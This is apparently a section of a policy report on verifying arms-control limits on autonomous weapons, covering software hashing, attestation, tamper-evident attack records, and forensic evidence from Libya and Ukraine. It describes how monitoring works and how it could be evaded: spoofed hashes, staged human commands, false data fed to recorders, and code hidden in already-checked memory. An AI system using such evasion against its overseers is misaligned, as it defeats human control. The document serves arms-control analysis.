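Inspectors must also be sure they are hashing the code the drone actually runs. If they rely on the drone to compute its own hash, altered software could report the original software's hash instead. They could read the memory directly with their own equipment, but the owner might fear that this equipment would copy secrets or leave something behind. The two sides could build and test a reader together, much as US and Soviet inspectors agreed on how to use neutron detectors to distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones.

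As an alternative to hashing, Mittelsteadt considers having the owner scramble the code so that it still runs but nobody can understand it. Inspectors could then keep a full copy for comparison. However, Mittelsteadt cites an estimate by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, that the best scrambling techniques took only about a day's work to undo.

### Watching electromagnetic emissions

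All electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals as they run, and a processor's signals vary with the work it is doing. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor to the drone after a successful inspection. The sensor would first record the patterns the approved software produces. If it later picked up an unfamiliar pattern, it would alert inspectors, who could re-examine the drone. The signals from a busy processor are too garbled to reveal much of its code, which helps protect the owner's secrets.

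The evidence for this comes from the related problem of detecting malicious software in embedded computers. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research that used such emissions to do so more than 99 per cent of the time. But a drone is exposed to much more electromagnetic noise than a computer in a laboratory. Power lines, radar and jamming could all interfere, and chips give off different signals as they age. An AI program may also produce different signals for different camera images. If each sensor gave one false alarm in 1,000 days, the brigade's 600 drones would produce about 18 a month, and inspectors would soon stop treating them as urgent.

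The sensor also has to get its warning to inspectors. A radio signal during flight could help an enemy find the drone. If the sensor instead stores the warning until the next inspection, a one-way drone destroys the evidence when it explodes. Monitoring emissions therefore makes most sense for aircraft that return to base, or for stored drones that someone regularly switches on for testing. Even then, it can detect an unfamiliar program only while that program is running.

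### What happens when the inspectors leave?

The main objection to all these inspections is that their results can go out of date within minutes. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) argues that if a permitted drone differs from a banned one only in its control software, armed forces would consider an inspection of that software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the drone passed, they could quickly load a version that attacks on its own. Altmann, who reached a similar conclusion in earlier work with Mark Gubrud, therefore still considers advance confirmation "virtually impossible".

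Lamberth and Scharre add that updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile. They consider intrusive inspections a weak option until someone solves this problem.

The objection is strongest where only software separates the AI from the weapon. If no wire connects the tracking computer to the release unit, a software update is not enough, and someone has to open the drone and add one. If that takes 20 minutes per drone, 20 technicians could convert the brigade's 600 drones in ten hours. That is slower than an update but still far too fast for a yearly inspection to catch. An army could convert its whole fleet in about the same time if each crew rewired its own drones. A missing wire gives more warning with large aircraft, because changing a weapons system usually means taking the aircraft out of service and testing it afterwards.

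### Checking continuously

One reply to the objection is to keep checking after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the drone that periodically hashes the drone's code and broadcasts the result, and Lamberth and Scharre discuss equipment that would alert inspectors to any change. An army could still load forbidden software, but other states would find out soon afterwards. That might satisfy Nitze's test, which requires detection in time to respond.

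Such alarms could be dangerous in a crisis. In Lamberth and Scharre's example, an army updates its software to improve performance on the eve of a conflict. The update triggers the alarm, and other states conclude that the army is breaking the treaty just when they most fear an attack. Requiring notice of updates might help in peacetime, but armies would hesitate to announce that they were preparing their weapons for use.

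Continuous checking is the least developed of the replies. Mittelsteadt calls both the hashing device and the emission sensor theoretical, and Lamberth and Scharre say the approach needs further technical advances. States would also have to accept foreign monitoring equipment on their weapons year-round, a much bigger concession than allowing a few inspection visits.

### Fixing the checkpoint in hardware

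Engineers could instead put the checkpoint where an update can't change it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest storing code that complies with a treaty in read-only memory or building it into an ASIC. The army could then update the drone's navigation and image recognition as often as it liked without changing the rule that only a person can order an attack. Read-only memory is an old and cheap technology, so making the part is not the difficulty.

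Keeping it there is difficult because the army owns the drone, and army technicians can replace a chip or run a wire around it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a more ambitious version, in which a tamper-resistant device would accompany a powerful AI chip and either report on what the chip does or enforce limits on it. States could use such devices to show that their drones require human involvement. A device that enforced the rule would offer a better guarantee of future behaviour than one that only reported, because a state could stop the reports and break its commitment at any moment.

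The paper is mainly about data centres and describes the use in weapons as "still quite speculative". It leaves open how to turn a treaty commitment into a rule that a chip can check, and how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war begins. Other states would also have to confirm that the device was properly built into the weapon without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. A rule about human control is particularly hard to write for a chip because even treaty negotiators have struggled to agree on what human control means.

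### Signed software and remote attestation

The most mature technology comes from ordinary computer security. Manufacturers can sign their software, and a device with "secure boot" checks the signature each time it starts and refuses to run anything else. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) covers this protection for small drones, along with remote attestation, in which a device proves to someone elsewhere what software it holds. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, describe a typical exchange:

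1. The inspector sends the drone a new random number, called a challenge.
2. A protected part of the drone's processor combines the challenge with the contents of its program memory and signs or seals the result with a secret key.
3. The drone sends this report back.
4. The inspector compares it with the answer that the approved software should give.

The challenge is different each time, so the drone can't reuse an old report. Unlike a plain hash, the report also comes from a protected part of the processor that the drone's other software cannot alter. In principle, inspectors could check thousands of drones in a depot without opening any of them.

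Another technique, proof of execution, shows that a device ran a particular function and that the function produced a given result. A drone could use it to prove that the checkpoint had examined a fire command before the bomb dropped. Earlier versions had to stop all other programs while the function ran, which would hardly be practical for a drone in flight. Joia Neto and colleagues removed that restriction and built a prototype on a commercial microcontroller, a small processor like those in many appliances. The prototype ran alongside an unmodified, widely used operating system with a modest loss of performance.

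The prototype is good evidence that small processors can do this, but the researchers designed it to protect an honest owner against hostile software. They explicitly excluded attacks by someone who can physically alter the hardware. In arms control, the owner is the one who might cheat, and has the tools and time to alter the drone. The owner may also have installed the secret key, in which case a valid report proves nothing to anyone else. Secure boot has the same problem, because an army that holds the signing key can sign an autonomous mode as easily as an approved update.

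A treaty could require a second signature from the treaty organisation before a drone accepts new software. That would stop an army from changing the checkpoint by itself, as long as the hardware remained intact. It would also give foreigners a veto over the army's updates. That might be tolerable for a short checkpoint program that rarely changes, but not for software that has to keep up with enemy jamming.

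Memory size is another obstacle. Joia Neto and colleagues worked with devices that have only dozens of kilobytes of memory, enough for a checkpoint but not for the image-recognition software on a Jetson Orin. Checking a larger memory takes longer, and a drone in flight can't pause its controls for the check. If the drone interrupts the check to keep flying, altered code could avoid detection by moving into memory that has already been checked. *SMARM+* (2026) works on one remedy, checking memory in a shuffled order, for devices that have to respond in real time.

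Researchers have also tried to extend attestation to whole fleets. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a scheme called SEDA for remotely checking the configurations of an entire swarm, but the 2026 survey of small drones still lists lightweight attestation for fleets as a subject for future research. Parts of this reply already work on real hardware, unlike the other replies when applied to drones. But the tests have dealt with hackers and faulty software, so nobody can yet assume that the methods would work against a government trying to deceive inspectors about its own weapons.

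### The US commission's judgement

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission also opposed a global ban on these weapons, so the judgement suited its policy. But it did not regard the problem as permanent. It expected binding limits would probably need effective verification, and asked the US Defense and Energy departments to develop technology that would give other countries confidence in a weapon without revealing sensitive details.

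Later work has not overturned the judgement as it applies to inspecting a weapon's abilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by two researchers at an Energy Department laboratory, still found that AI has nothing comparable to the physical measurements used for nuclear weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which is about AI chips and data centres, rates physical inspection as ready to use now. But it also cites an assessment that the strictest form of AI auditing, which combines short-notice visits, hardware attestation and continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Monitoring a drone in the hands of soldiers is harder than monitoring a data centre.

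Altmann accepts that inspectors can't rule out an autonomous mode in advance, but rejects the conclusion that a ban is unverifiable. Altmann proposes that states keep hashed records of each attack, which investigators could check afterwards for evidence of human control. If that works, the commission's judgement was too broad, because a treaty could require human control of every attack without anyone having to prove what a weapon can do.

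The judgement also seems too sweeping for large armed aircraft. A state could design a new one with a separate release unit, put the checkpoint in read-only memory, and let inspectors seal the unit and return every few months. To cheat, the state would have to break the seals and modify its aircraft one at a time, which for a fleet of a few hundred might take long enough for inspectors to notice. The commission's description is still accurate for small one-way drones, which have no release unit and which soldiers rebuild and reprogram at the front.

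## How could a state prove that a human controlled an attack?

An army may be able to prove that people ordered its drones' attacks, even though it can hardly prove that the drones are unable to attack on their own. Gubrud and Altmann built a verification scheme on this idea in 2013, and Altmann restated it in 2024. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) argued that states might well be able to verify a rule that an accountable person must decide on every use of force. The army would have to produce evidence of a human order for each attack.

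### From the console to the treaty organisation

Under the scheme, the control station saves the video and other data the operator saw during each attack, film of the console showing the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys that the two people must look after and that the weapon will not work without. The record runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack.

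The weapon stores its own record of when it launched a missile or fired a gun and of the data its systems produced. The state keeps both records in what Altmann calls black boxes.

The station and the weapon also each have a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software anyone may examine. The station's glass box stores the time of the order and a cryptographic hash of the station's record. Gubrud and Altmann call the time and hash together a "use of force identifier", which serves as a code for the attack. The weapon's glass box stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's record. It can detect the firing by itself or from a signal the weapon provides.

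Immediately after the attack, the station sends its attack code to the weapon over the radio link, and the weapon's glass box stores a copy. The copy is evidence that the weapon was in contact with that station.

Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit periodically to download the codes and check that the glass boxes work and that nobody has moved them. In Altmann's later version, stations can also send their codes to a national server, from which the organisation can collect them over a secure channel.

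Later, the organisation picks attacks to examine, either at random or because something, such as an implausibly fast reaction, has raised doubts. The state hands over the original records, and the organisation hashes them and compares the results with the codes it already holds. Altmann would wait until the information no longer affects the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year.

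Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack. A single hash over the whole record does not allow that, because the organisation needs every bit of the record to recompute the hash. A standard remedy is to hash the video, the commands and the identities separately and then hash the list of hashes. The state could then release the commands while withholding images that reveal the quality of the drone's camera.

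The two authors also say that anyone who broke into the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes but not of the times stored with them. An enemy could learn from one station's list of times how often its crew attacks and at what hours. The station could hide the times by hashing them along with the record, but then the organisation could not compare them until the state released that record.

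### One attack, four checks

Suppose one of the brigade's larger drones carries a small missile and returns to base after each flight. The times and codes in this example are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

1. At 14:32:05.0, the operator marks a truck on the screen.
2. At 14:32:11.2, the operator orders the launch. The station's glass box stores this time and, once the record is complete, its hash, 7C41.
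3. At 14:32:11.9, which is 0.7 seconds after the order, the drone's glass box detects the launch. It stores this time and the hash of the drone's record, B20E.
4. At 14:32:14.0, the station's attack code reaches the drone, and the drone's glass box stores it.

Inspectors download all of this at their next visit. Six months later, the organisation asks for the records. Before handing them over, an officer cuts the two seconds of the station's video in which a bus drives into view behind the truck.

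| Check | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the station's record | 19F3 instead of 7C41, so it fails | Someone changed the record after the attack |
| Hash of the drone's record | B20E, so it passes | The drone's data are unchanged |
| Order of the two times | 11.2 comes before 11.9, so it passes | The order could have caused the launch |
| Station's code on the drone | 7C41, so it passes | The drone had a link to this station, and 7C41 was the original hash |

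The failed check does not show that the officer removed a bus, or that anyone meant to deceive, because a damaged disk or a change of video format would also alter the hash. The state would therefore have to keep exact copies of the original files, and the treaty would need a rule for lost or damaged records. But the state could not blame the organisation for misfiling the code, because the drone's glass box holds the same code.

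The recorded times would also show whether the drone had fired by itself and the operator had pressed the button afterwards to hide this. If the drone had fired at 14:32:10.5 and the operator had pressed the button 0.7 seconds later, the launch would be recorded before the order.

This check depends on two clocks agreeing closely. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day, which is longer than the interval in the example. If the crew set both clocks just before take-off, the error after a half-hour flight would be a few hundredths of a second. After a 20-hour flight, it could exceed a second, so a drone that stays up that long would need a better clock.

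Gubrud and Altmann require only that the order come before the shot and set no limit on the time between them. An operator could press the button at 14:10, then leave the drone to search for 22 minutes and choose a truck on its own. The timestamps would meet the requirement, but anyone who watched the recording would notice that no truck was on the screen when the operator pressed the button. A treaty could limit the gap to a few seconds for missile launches, and might allow a much longer one for a drone that flies into its target.

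If all four checks pass, the organisation knows that the records have not changed since the glass boxes hashed them, that an order preceded the launch, and that the drone and the station had a working link at about that time. Mittelsteadt notes that researchers have found weaknesses in some hash functions, but considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could forge a match with the best ones.

### Did the operator understand the target?

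A match is much weaker evidence of what the operator was thinking. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that identified stale data as the likely cause. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, an AI-driven intelligence platform, still classified the school as a military compound, and its users deferred to it. If those users had recorded their approval under the Gubrud–Altmann scheme, the record could have passed every check.

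The 2013 paper distinguishes between giving an order and making a judgement. It criticises a US directive for leaving unclear what it means to "select" a target, including whether saying "Go" would be enough when the operator is offered only one. It proposes that the operator take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to attack it. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on software to recognise targets or even to process the raw data, and would otherwise have to hold fire. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out most drone video, which software compresses and sharpens before anyone sees it.

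A record can help to test part of this standard. It would show whether software had already drawn a box around the truck when the operator marked it, and that 6.2 seconds passed between the marking and the order. A record that begins shortly before the selection would not show whether 6.2 seconds was enough, because an operator who had already followed the truck for an hour would need less time than one who had just sat down. Longer records would help, but they would reveal more about how the army finds its targets.

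The attack codes may be more informative together than individually. If a station's codes show 40 orders in ten minutes, its crew spent an average of 15 seconds on each. The organisation can calculate this without opening any records, and it would have good reason to ask what the crew was doing in that time.

There is also no agreed standard of control to compare the records with. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) describes proposals that range from an ability to cancel, suspend or modify attacks to direct control "at all times". The scheme suits the strict end of this range. If a treaty required only that someone could cancel an attack, a lawful attack might involve no command, and the state would have to use the record to prove that a person was watching and chose not to step in. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control”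 in LAWS Regulation?* argues that "meaningful human control" has not yet provided a clear and enforceable standard. It also quotes a US objection that focusing on "control" would obscure the real difficulties.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar problem for civilian regulators, who can use checklists, which are simple but may not work, or experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. The four checks are a checklist. An experiment might involve inserting false targets into an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. That would be much better evidence of human judgement, but it would show a rival how easily the army's operators can be fooled. The results may also not hold for a tired crew under fire.

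### Lost links and destroyed drones

A person may choose the target before jamming cuts the radio link and an image tracker finishes the attack. In that case, the station's code may never reach the drone, and the drone's glass box would look the same as that of a drone that lost contact early and found its own target.

Neither version of the scheme has a rule for this case. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (Altmann, 2019), a statement to a committee of the German parliament, says that human supervision and control require lasting communication links. On that basis, a treaty could forbid drones to attack without a link. The US directive on autonomy, as quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), is looser. If a weapon can't complete an engagement in the time its commander and operator intended, it must either stop or request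 further input from the operator. Without a link, the weapon can't get that input, so it would have to stop. An army that bought image trackers to defeat jamming is unlikely to accept that requirement.

The station could instead send a code as soon as the operator marks the target, while the link still works. This would prove that the station was in contact with the drone when the operator chose the target, but not that the drone then hit that target. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable can receive the code through the cable, which jamming does not affect.

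A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own record, so in Altmann's 2024 version the drone sends its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and the station computes and stores both hashes. This also saves money, because a brigade with 40 control stations could use 40 sets of equipment instead of fitting a glass box to every cheap quadcopter.

If both hashes come from the station, the scheme loses the main strength of the original design, in which two separate devices recorded the same event. A state then has to tamper with only one place to make the hashes agree. The drone also needs a working link in its last seconds, when it is often low behind trees or close to a jammer. Altmann lists rules for weapons that destroy themselves among the work still to do. Most of the brigade's 600 drones are probably of this type, so the scheme is least developed for the weapons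 in widest use.

### Unregistered drones and staged commands

Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. A state could still keep some drones off the register, and their attacks would produce no codes. If a witness films a strike and no registered station has a code for that moment, the missing code is evidence of a violation.

This works well when attacks are rare. Suppose an army makes 5,000 drone attacks a day, or about one every 17 seconds. A strike whose time is known only to the nearest minute would match three or four codes, and the army could claim any of them, so the codes would also need to include a place or the identity of the weapon. Gubrud mentioned in 2014 that the records might tie an attack to a place, but an exact position would make the organisation's database far more useful to an enemy. For large hidden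 forces, Gubrud relied on routine inspections of bases and factories and on national intelligence.

The hash prevents an army from inventing a record months later, since the record would have to match a code already on file, but an army could still stage one during the attack. Software could choose the target and turn on a light, and a soldier at the console could press the button every time. The film would show real hands, the order would come before the shot, and every hash would match. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command was the action of a particular person, and claim only that the evidence can be made hard to forge. The film and the personal keys make it harder to leave the soldier out altogether, but do much less to show that the soldier made any decision.

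An army might also feed the glass box false data. The box hashes whatever reaches it, including a generated video or a command that no one gave. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), which is mainly about inspecting nuclear warheads, notes that weapon owners have a strong incentive to cheat a measurement. It calls authentication, or checking that equipment is genuine and has not been tampered with, an open problem in arms control.

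Computer scientists have made some progress on detecting edits to logs that an attacker controls. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) considers autonomous robots that an attacker fully controls, possibly including the hardware. A secure chip seals each log entry with part of a secret key and then destroys that part, while an auditor keeps a full copy of the key somewhere safe. Anyone who later edits the log can't recreate the seals, so the auditor can detect the change. The method assumes that the attacker can't extract secrets from the chip. It also protects entries only after they are logged, so an owner who logs a false entry gets a valid seal for it.

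Altmann argues that cheating, and countermeasures against it, need systematic study. Collecting the codes within minutes would leave a state very little time to fabricate a record, but it would not prevent the state from having a soldier simply press a button whenever a light comes on.

### Guns that fire by themselves

Defensive guns on warships and some bases can fire without operator input. Sari gives the American Phalanx as an example and lists the Dutch Goalkeeper and the German MANTIS as similar. No one orders each burst, so a lawful burst would fail the check on the sequence of times.

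A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds, according to Altmann's 2019 statement, so a person could hardly react in time to shoot it down. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore exempt automatic defences against such missiles if they protect a vehicle or place with people in it and an accountable person supervises them. Under their proposal, the weapon should wait for a human decision for as long as it safely can and must never fire at people on its own. The scheme would still require records, presumably showing who switched on the automatic mode and what was approaching when the gun fired.

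Those records would be fairly persuasive for a gun on a ship, because radar data can show that its target was a missile heading for the ship. They would be less persuasive for a gun on a truck that moves with advancing troops and can shoot at anything in the air. Sari's list of similar systems also includes the Harpy and Harop, which are Israeli loitering munitions, so a treaty exemption defined only by automatic operation could extend well beyond defensive guns. Altmann's 2024 article still lists automatic defences as a matter to investigate.

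### If a state won't hand over the record

The state holds the records, so it can refuse to release them. The organisation would then have a hash proving that a record existed, but could not learn what the record contained. Altmann says it is unknown whether states will make original records available, and relies on their interest in demonstrating compliance. An honest state gains from refuting false accusations, but a state that had broken the rule would gain more by withholding its records.

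For serious cases, the 2013 paper suggests private talks, then formal consultations, and then the UN Security Council. The United States and Russia, which both oppose binding rules, can each veto a Security Council resolution. A treaty could make refusing to disclose evidence a violation in itself, so the organisation would not have to guess what the evidence contains.

Even a small right to withhold records for reasons of secrecy would undermine random checks. If 1 per cent of an army's attacks break the rule, a random sample of 230 records will contain only two or three violations on average. A state that may withhold five records from the sample could usually withhold all the violations. Letting an inspector view sensitive records on the state's own premises would be safer than letting the state withhold them.

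### What armies already record

According to Altmann, armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so the scheme would need only the hashing software, the glass boxes and a way to read them. The cost would be negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. This sounds right for a Reaper, whose crew works at a fixed computer console, but it seems optimistic for a drone pilot in a trench with goggles and a hand controller, who would also need a camera pointed at the controls and a personal key. Routine recordings are also not enough as treaty evidence, because an army can edit or delete them before anyone outside has a hash.

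Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme or published a simulation of it. Gubrud and Altmann called it a conceptual sketch in 2013, and in 2024 Altmann was still asking engineers to develop and simulate the glass boxes. For hardware tests, he points to joint projects such as the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads.

Several later designs resemble parts of it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) is a draft open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, which continuously logs sensor data and internal state so that investigators can find out why the robot caused an accident. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof box on an armed drone that stores every sensor reading, with its time and origin, and the drone's response. Human experts confirm the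 tasks before take-off and the box then acts as the drone's command centre, so the log can be complete and unaltered without containing any human order to strike.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes hashing records of civilian AI agents and the people overseeing them, and storing the hashes outside the company, for example on a blockchain or with a time-stamping service. An army that also stored its hashes externally could not secretly replace them before an inspection. The paper's stated aim is only to let auditors tell whether a record has been changed.

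*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) describes a design in which a defence organisation can require several designated officers to give approval, each through a separate system, before a weapon may use force, so that one compromised component cannot authorise an attack. But the paper also describes applying the commander's judgement to each engagement "at the speed of the system". That suggests software carrying out instructions the commander approved earlier, and a record of the software's approval would not be evidence that a human made a new decision. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

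States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they lodge their codes with a trusted intermediary, which could confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then release its video with some hope of being believed. This would fit the voluntary exchange of information that the United States proposed in September 2026, although the proposal does not mention records of attacks.

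### Is a check after several months soon enough?

A delay of six months or a year is far too long to meet Nitze's test, which requires detecting a violation in time to respond. An army that switched thousands of drones to autonomous attack could win a three-week war before the organisation asked for its first record.

The organisation could make some checks sooner. Once it has both sets of codes, it can compare the times and look for the station's code on the weapon without seeing any record. If 2,000 launches in one week had no order before them, the organisation would find out within days from a server that passed on the codes daily, which might be soon enough to matter. This would not work for drones that explode on their targets, because all their codes come from the station. A state planning a campaign of launches without orders could also disconnect the server on the first day. An honest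 army might disconnect it too, for fear that an enemy would use the connection to break into its network.

Verification can discourage cheating even when it comes too late to stop it. Mittelsteadt argues that a method that fails Nitze's test can still reduce harm if a state can't be sure of escaping discovery. Gubrud went further and expected the risk of exposure to be enough to deter cheating. That seems doubtful for a government that expects to win quickly and face its accusers from a stronger position. It is more plausible for individual officers, whose identity codes are in the record and who could face trial years later. A delay of a year would matter much less in an inquiry into a single unlawful attack on a village, if the state had kept the record and agreed to release it.

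## What can battlefield evidence show about autonomous use?

Armies in Ukraine lose so many drones that both sides have a steady supply of enemy wreckage to examine. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that verification should use this wreckage. Arms control has traditionally looked for states making or buying forbidden weapons, which works for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because they require special materials and skills. But a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets at home that fire by themselves. Kallenborn proposes that investigators instead look for signs that a state is using or has used a forbidden weapon in combat, so that other states can respond with sanctions or other penalties.

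The essay draws on an article by Kallenborn and Plichta in the *RUSI Journal* about drone forensics, the examination of recovered drones and their data. Kallenborn doesn't expect such forensics to stop every violation, but thinks it could deter the worst ones and encourage norms of responsible use.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Evidence that an attack was autonomous is strong if investigators would rarely find it after an attack in which a person chose the target. By that standard, a complete drone log would be the best evidence, because it records the attack itself. Kallenborn lists flight logs, altitude data, images and video among the data investigators may recover. A log might show that the last command arrived at 14:02, that the software recognised three vehicles at 14:09, and that the drone dived at one of them a few seconds later.

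Emerging Europe's *From battlefield to courtroom* claims that an AI targeting system generates a record of every target it considers, rejects or engages. That seems optimistic, since a program stores only what its developers programmed it to store, and a one-way drone usually destroys its own memory. A log can also mislead. If the operator marked a truck just before jamming cut the link, the log would show a flight without operator contact followed by an attack, although a person had chosen the truck. Investigators would have to find the entry for the marking, and a missing entry might only mean that the software never recorded markings.

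A recovered drone that seems unable to receive commands is also strong evidence of autonomous use, in Kallenborn's view. But an army may have sent it to fixed coordinates, or the examiners may have missed the receiver. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes Russian photographs of antennas inside the wings of a Ukrainian Hornet drone. According to a Russian military blogger, the drone's control signal blends in with civilian wifi traffic. Examiners therefore have to open the airframe and trace the wiring, preferably on several wrecks of the same model in case an explosion destroyed the receiver on one.

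A missing receiver is stronger evidence of an autonomous attack if the army rarely uses that model without a receiver in other attacks. Suppose investigators initially assume that one in ten attacks with the model is autonomous, and that half of the drones in those attacks have no receiver. If only 1 per cent of the drones in other attacks lack one, finding a drone without a receiver raises the probability of an autonomous attack from 10 to about 85 per cent. If the army often sends the same model to fixed coordinates, so that 20 per cent of the drones in other attacks lack a receiver, the probability rises only to about 22 per cent.

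The number of drones in an attack can also be evidence of autonomous use. Kallenborn considers it unlikely that people could control or coordinate hundreds of drones at once. But they could program each drone's route beforehand, as the organisers of drone light shows do with thousands. Investigators would therefore need to see how the drones respond to events. If 100 drones approach a column of lorries and each follows a different lorry when the column scatters, fixed routes can't explain their movements. Even then, a commander might have approved the whole column as a target and left the software to assign a lorry to each drone. Investigators would also need to know how many operators there were to calculate a ratio of drones to operators.

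Reaction speed is harder to use as evidence. A person needs about a quarter of a second to respond to a simple signal on a screen, and longer to choose between targets or if the video arrives with a delay. If a drone turns towards a lorry a tenth of a second after it comes into view, software is steering. But an image tracker following a lorry a person has already marked reacts just as fast, so only the first turn towards a new target would count as evidence. A tenth of a second is only three frames of ordinary video at 30 frames a second, and film shot from the ground doesn't show when the lorry entered the drone's view. A state could also program in a half-second delay to make the drone's reactions seem human. Kallenborn says only that such reactions "may be observable" with suitable sensors and data processing.

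An AI processor is the weakest of these signs because the same hardware can keep tracking a target that a person chose, and Kallenborn agrees that finding one is not conclusive. Institute for the Study of War analysts found that drones with machine learning still generally needed some communication with an operator, who had to identify targets. Kallenborn treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities. That is probably too confident for small drones, since Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough to run them autonomously.

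Kallenborn would also look for evidence outside the drone, in intercepted orders, training, doctrine and public policy. An intercepted order to switch on an autonomous mode would be excellent evidence, if an intelligence agency were willing to reveal it. Public policy is much weaker evidence. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine officially does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Yet its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Both statements may be true, since a state can test a weapon without fielding it.

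### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous allegation of an autonomous attack comes from Libya's civil war. In 2020, forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord drove those of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. According to a United Nations (2021) report by the panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo, Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes at its target. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack targets without a data link to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

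The passage is less specific than the headlines about it. Because the panel wrote "or", a reader can't tell whether a piloted aircraft or a Kargu-2 struck any particular convoy. The sentence about the missing data link describes how the weapons could operate but doesn't connect this to an attack. In its account of the fighting, the panel gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike and doesn't mention anyone examining a Kargu-2's memory. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* pointed out that the report did not establish whether the drone had killed anyone or whether it was in autonomous or manual mode.

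The panel did find that Turkey had violated the embargo by supplying the Kargu-2. It dated its identification of the weapon to 27 May 2020. The panel's job was to identify such violations, and a transfer violates an embargo whether or not the recipient later uses the weapon autonomously.

The panel listed its sources for the passage as confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, its own analysis, two think-tank publications and social media commentary. The Aviation Week article *UN* traced the claim about the Kargu-2 to a single confidential source, but the footnote citing that source in the UN report belongs to a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones. Theatrum Belli, a French defence site, objected that the panel had gathered most of its evidence remotely and could hardly establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals.

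Turkish officials denied the allegation. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and that people also controlled the flight to the target. But TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* also quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." Ozgur Guleryuz, chief executive of the manufacturer STM, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. According to EurAsian Times, Guleryuz said that the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart.

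The evidence that a Kargu-2 drone could attack alone is fairly good. Its manufacturer, STM, had an obvious interest in denying it, and STM's website had described an autonomous mode in which AI algorithms identify a target. Kallenborn, quoted in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), said the drone could clearly attack people autonomously, but that it was unclear whether it had.

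Even if investigators knew exactly what a Kargu-2 did, they might still disagree about whether the attack was autonomous. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that the drones could probably identify moving objects but lacked other abilities that people associate with lethal autonomy, such as prioritizing objectives. It also counted programming the mission as a form of human control.

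### Drones recovered in Ukraine

Ukrainian examiners have been able to study the weapons' computers, which the Libya panel did not describe. They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin or a related Jetson computer in each of these weapons, but the rest of the evidence varies considerably from weapon to weapon.

| Weapon | Published | What examiners found besides the Nvidia computer | What the evidence supports |
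|---|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | June 2025 | Camera, laser-based sensor, one GPS module, mobile-network modem | It could probably find targets alone, and a pilot could also fly it |
| Shahed MS001 drone | June 2025 | New signal-processing unit and better video streaming | It could process images on board |
| Molniya drone | July and August 2026 | Camera, terrain images, target-recognition code, no antenna | It had no pilot after launch and could choose an object to hit |
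| S-71M cruise missile | August 2026 | Markings dating the computer to March 2025 | Russia obtained the part despite export restrictions |

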